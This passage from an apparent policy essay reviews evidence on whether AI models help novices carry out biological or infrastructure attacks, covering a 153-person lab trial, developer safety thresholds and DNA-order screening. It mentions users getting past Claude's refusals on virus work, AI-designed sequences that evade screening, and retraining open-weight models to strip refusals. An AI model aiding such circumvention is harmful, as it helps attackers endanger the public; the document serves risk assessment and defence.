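Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they believe the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year, including teenagers, enter a competition to engineer biological systems.

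These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, usually with teachers and a working laboratory, but not that basic skills would be enough for an attack. The head of Aum's programme had advanced training in virology, but Bleek says he lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria.

Expert judgement also affects how much a group gains from trying again. A fraudster can see whether a victim has paid, but a laboratory experiment can fail for many reasons that look alike, and somebody who can't tell them apart may repeat the same mistake for months. An AI system that diagnosed failures reliably would make a group's tolerance of failure much more useful, while one that gave confident but wrong diagnoses could send the group in the wrong direction.

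### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment on this question. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions on how to do the tasks. The AI models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

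The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive and growing (68.8% against 55.3%), but it fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

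Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than two and a half times the chance. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

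The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the main result does not prove that AI doesn't help. The trial is better evidence against very large effects. For example, a fivefold increase on a typical task would be hard to reconcile with the results, at least for novices using these models.

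Participants in the trial could tolerate failure, because they could try each task as often as they liked and a failed attempt brought no danger of arrest. These conditions are close to ideal for someone who relies on retries, yet 144 of the 153 participants did not complete the core tasks in eight weeks. An attacker could take longer but would also have more to do, because Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and the laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

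A success rate of about 6% is still some cause for concern. If it applied to 20 novices working independently, there would be a 70% chance that at least one completed the core tasks. The remaining obstacles could still stop all of them from carrying out an attack, but the average novice is a poor guide to how far the most successful one would get.

### Was it lack of skill or bad advice?

Some people took the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, suggests that the AI models were also at fault. It examined one task in which participants had to choose materials from a list before starting lab work. They could do this entirely at a computer, so AI should have been able to help.

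Hong and colleagues counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing correctly, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which makes the manual work look like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate in the manual part could have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

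The higher figure may overstate how easy the manual work was, since people who saw through bad advice were probably also more careful in the laboratory, but the analysis still weakens the idea that inexperience alone held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes identified in the analysis and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect a future trial to find a larger benefit, but only a new trial can show how much the better advice would help novices succeed in the laboratory.

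Work at a computer already shows larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes even experts. A review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, and this one measures correct answers, while the 1.4 from the laboratory measures completed physical tasks. They still conclude that AI currently helps much more with digital work than with physical work.

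Neither study tested experts. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends new trial designs for testing them. It also says that nobody yet knows whether trials like Hong and colleagues' overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. An expert could recognise bad advice and ask better questions, so AI might add more to an expert's chance of success than to a novice's, even if the expert learned less from it.

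### What developers' thresholds mean

AI developers have to decide how to release a model before such questions are settled. Several set capability thresholds in advance and require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in 2025, meaning they could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3. Both companies described these decisions as precautions, because they could not rule out that the models had crossed the thresholds for biological or chemical weapons, though they lacked definitive evidence that the models had. Google DeepMind added safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning in its own tests.

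Developers' decisions to add safeguards are compatible with the disappointing laboratory results. Adding safeguards to a harmless model means some biologists will have legitimate questions refused, while leaving them out of a dangerous one could lead to deaths. A developer can therefore reasonably add safeguards even when the probability of harm is small, so its decision to do so is weak evidence that an attack would succeed.

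The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a more recent trial with similar limits. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon, with help from either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Reflection wanted to learn whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available. The participants did no laboratory work, and the study was too small for statistically significant results. Reflection therefore treats it as only one piece of evidence and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

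The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the overall evidence mixed. One study reported that AI helped substantially with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies had found little or no help. Many of the earlier studies were small, and all of them quickly became outdated as models improved. Researchers test people on harmless substitutes because laws and treaties restrict work on real weapons and publishing the results could be dangerous. Much of what governments know is classified.

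### One success among many attempts

The best argument for applying the reliability asymmetry to catastrophic attacks is that the risk depends on all attackers combined. Each group may fail almost every time, but a single success by any of them is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose attackers make 20 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. If AI raises the success rate to 2%, that chance rises to 33%. If AI also attracts enough new groups to double the number of attempts, it rises to 55%, even though each attempt still has a 98% chance of failing.

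The number of attempts is the weak point in this argument. Bleek counts Aum's programme and the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001 as the only two known attempts by non-state attackers to make and release anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. His count is more than ten years old and cannot include undiscovered plots, but all such groups together are still known to have made fewer attempts than a spammer makes in a second.

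AI could raise the number of attempts by making the work look feasible to people who would not otherwise have started. But if these people all use the same few models, they may receive the same wrong advice, as many of the novices apparently did. Their attempts would then not be independent, and 20 groups might have little more chance of success than one. All of the groups could also get past the error at once, when a developer releases a model that gets the answer right.

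Forecasters seem to expect other obstacles to remain. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that participants estimated the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. That is a large increase in a terrible risk, but much less than fivefold. These forecasts deserve some caution, since experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

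The most dangerous attackers may not be novices. Chan and colleagues distinguish lone attackers, who lack skill and equipment, from organised groups, which can pool both, and from insiders, who already have access to a laboratory. States may gain the least in relative terms because they are already capable, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands. In Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, the security specialist Filippa Lentzos similarly argues that AI amplifies existing expertise.

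The same article describes five cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some got around its restrictions after it refused their first requests. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so these cases don't prove that the researchers were developing weapons. They suggest, however, that developers should worry about skilled users as well as beginners.

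### Biological attacks and attacks on infrastructure

Hospitals, power grids and water systems depend on computers, so attackers can target them with the methods of ordinary cybercrime. This strengthens the case that attackers can tolerate failure in such attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that defenders in critical sectors have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, which makes the tools harder to adopt.

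Disrupting a system is also easier than controlling it. An attacker who wants to close a hospital may only need to make its records unavailable. One who wants to damage a power station's machinery has to understand the equipment, give it the right commands and keep the operators from intervening. An unreliable AI agent is more useful for the first job than the second, because random errors can cause disruption but rarely produce a precise result.

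A botched cyberattack can therefore be very harmful, as NotPetya was, whereas Aum's botched biological releases mostly went unnoticed.

| Consideration | Biological attack | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps must work together | Yes, including physical work | Yes for control, less so for disruption |
| Each attempt is slow and costly | Yes | Preparation may be slow, but attackers can reuse software on many targets |
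| Mistakes can harm or expose the attacker | Both | Mainly exposure |
| Few groups try | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Many groups break into networks, but few seek damage across a society |
| One success may be enough | Yes, if it causes an epidemic | Rarely, unless many systems fail together |
| Harm can spread by itself | Only if the disease is contagious | Only among machines with a shared weakness |
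| Disruption needs less precision than control | Little help, because the agent must still work | Yes |

An attacker whose weapon spread by itself could reach millions of people with a single success. But neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin, the two agents Aum tried to use, normally passes from person to person. Chan and colleagues also point out that generating a new genetic sequence is very different from creating a dangerous organism, which would need several harmful properties at once. They knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

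A computer worm can spread on its own, but it can't infect machines that lack the weakness it exploits, and engineers can often restore the ones it damages. If an attack closed one hospital for a week, people could die, but it would not be a society-wide catastrophe. To cause one, an attacker would have to disable many systems at once and keep them down while thousands of people worked to repair them. Serious local harm is therefore easier to cause because disrupting systems is easier than controlling them, but this is weaker evidence that an attacker could cause a lasting national collapse.

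### Materials, equipment and know-how

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a biological attack requires obtaining materials, using specialised equipment and applying tacit know-how. AI may make information easier to get, but governments can still intervene at these later steps. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls.

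The case for controlling materials is strong. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. Aum avoided traceable purchases, which suggests that such controls can work even when they catch no one. They also make a failed attempt riskier for the group, since a suspicious order can lead the police to it before it has made anything. If each check exposes half of the groups that attempt a purchase, and the checks are independent, a group that must pass three of them has a 12.5% chance of getting through. Imperfect screening can therefore be valuable against attackers who need to avoid notice.

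Screening has weaknesses, however. Many systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can help design sequences that work the same way but look different. Laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines, so checks on commercial orders will not catch everything. The United States has imposed new requirements on orders of synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a report in Science listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

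Equipment is a less dependable barrier. *AI让生物武器更易研发 专家：知识门槛正在降低*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports experts' view that an attacker would still need equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars. That would stop many individuals, but Aum had millions. Automation may also reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA using instructions written by an AI model. Somebody still had to provide the robot and prepare the work, but a group with money could use a robot for some of the manual work its members lacked the skill to do.

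Know-how is a barrier, but it is hard to restrict. A government can require companies to check their customers, but it can't easily stop people from practising basic laboratory skills, which thousands of students learn every year. AI developers can train their models to refuse to help with dangerous work, and this may matter more as the models get better at diagnosing failed experiments. It does little for open-weight models, because users can retrain them to remove the refusals.

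These controls also stop some attackers better than others. An insider may already have approved access to materials, and a state can make its own. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis concluding that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments will mostly have to deter a state. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that, for similar reasons, RAND favours several layers of protection, including limits on access to AI, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence.

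Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore most convincing for novices and small groups, which need to buy what they lack and can be caught doing so. That risk has no close equivalent in attacks on infrastructure. Someone who attacks a hospital's computers needs no regulated material and can practise on copies of the software without attracting attention.
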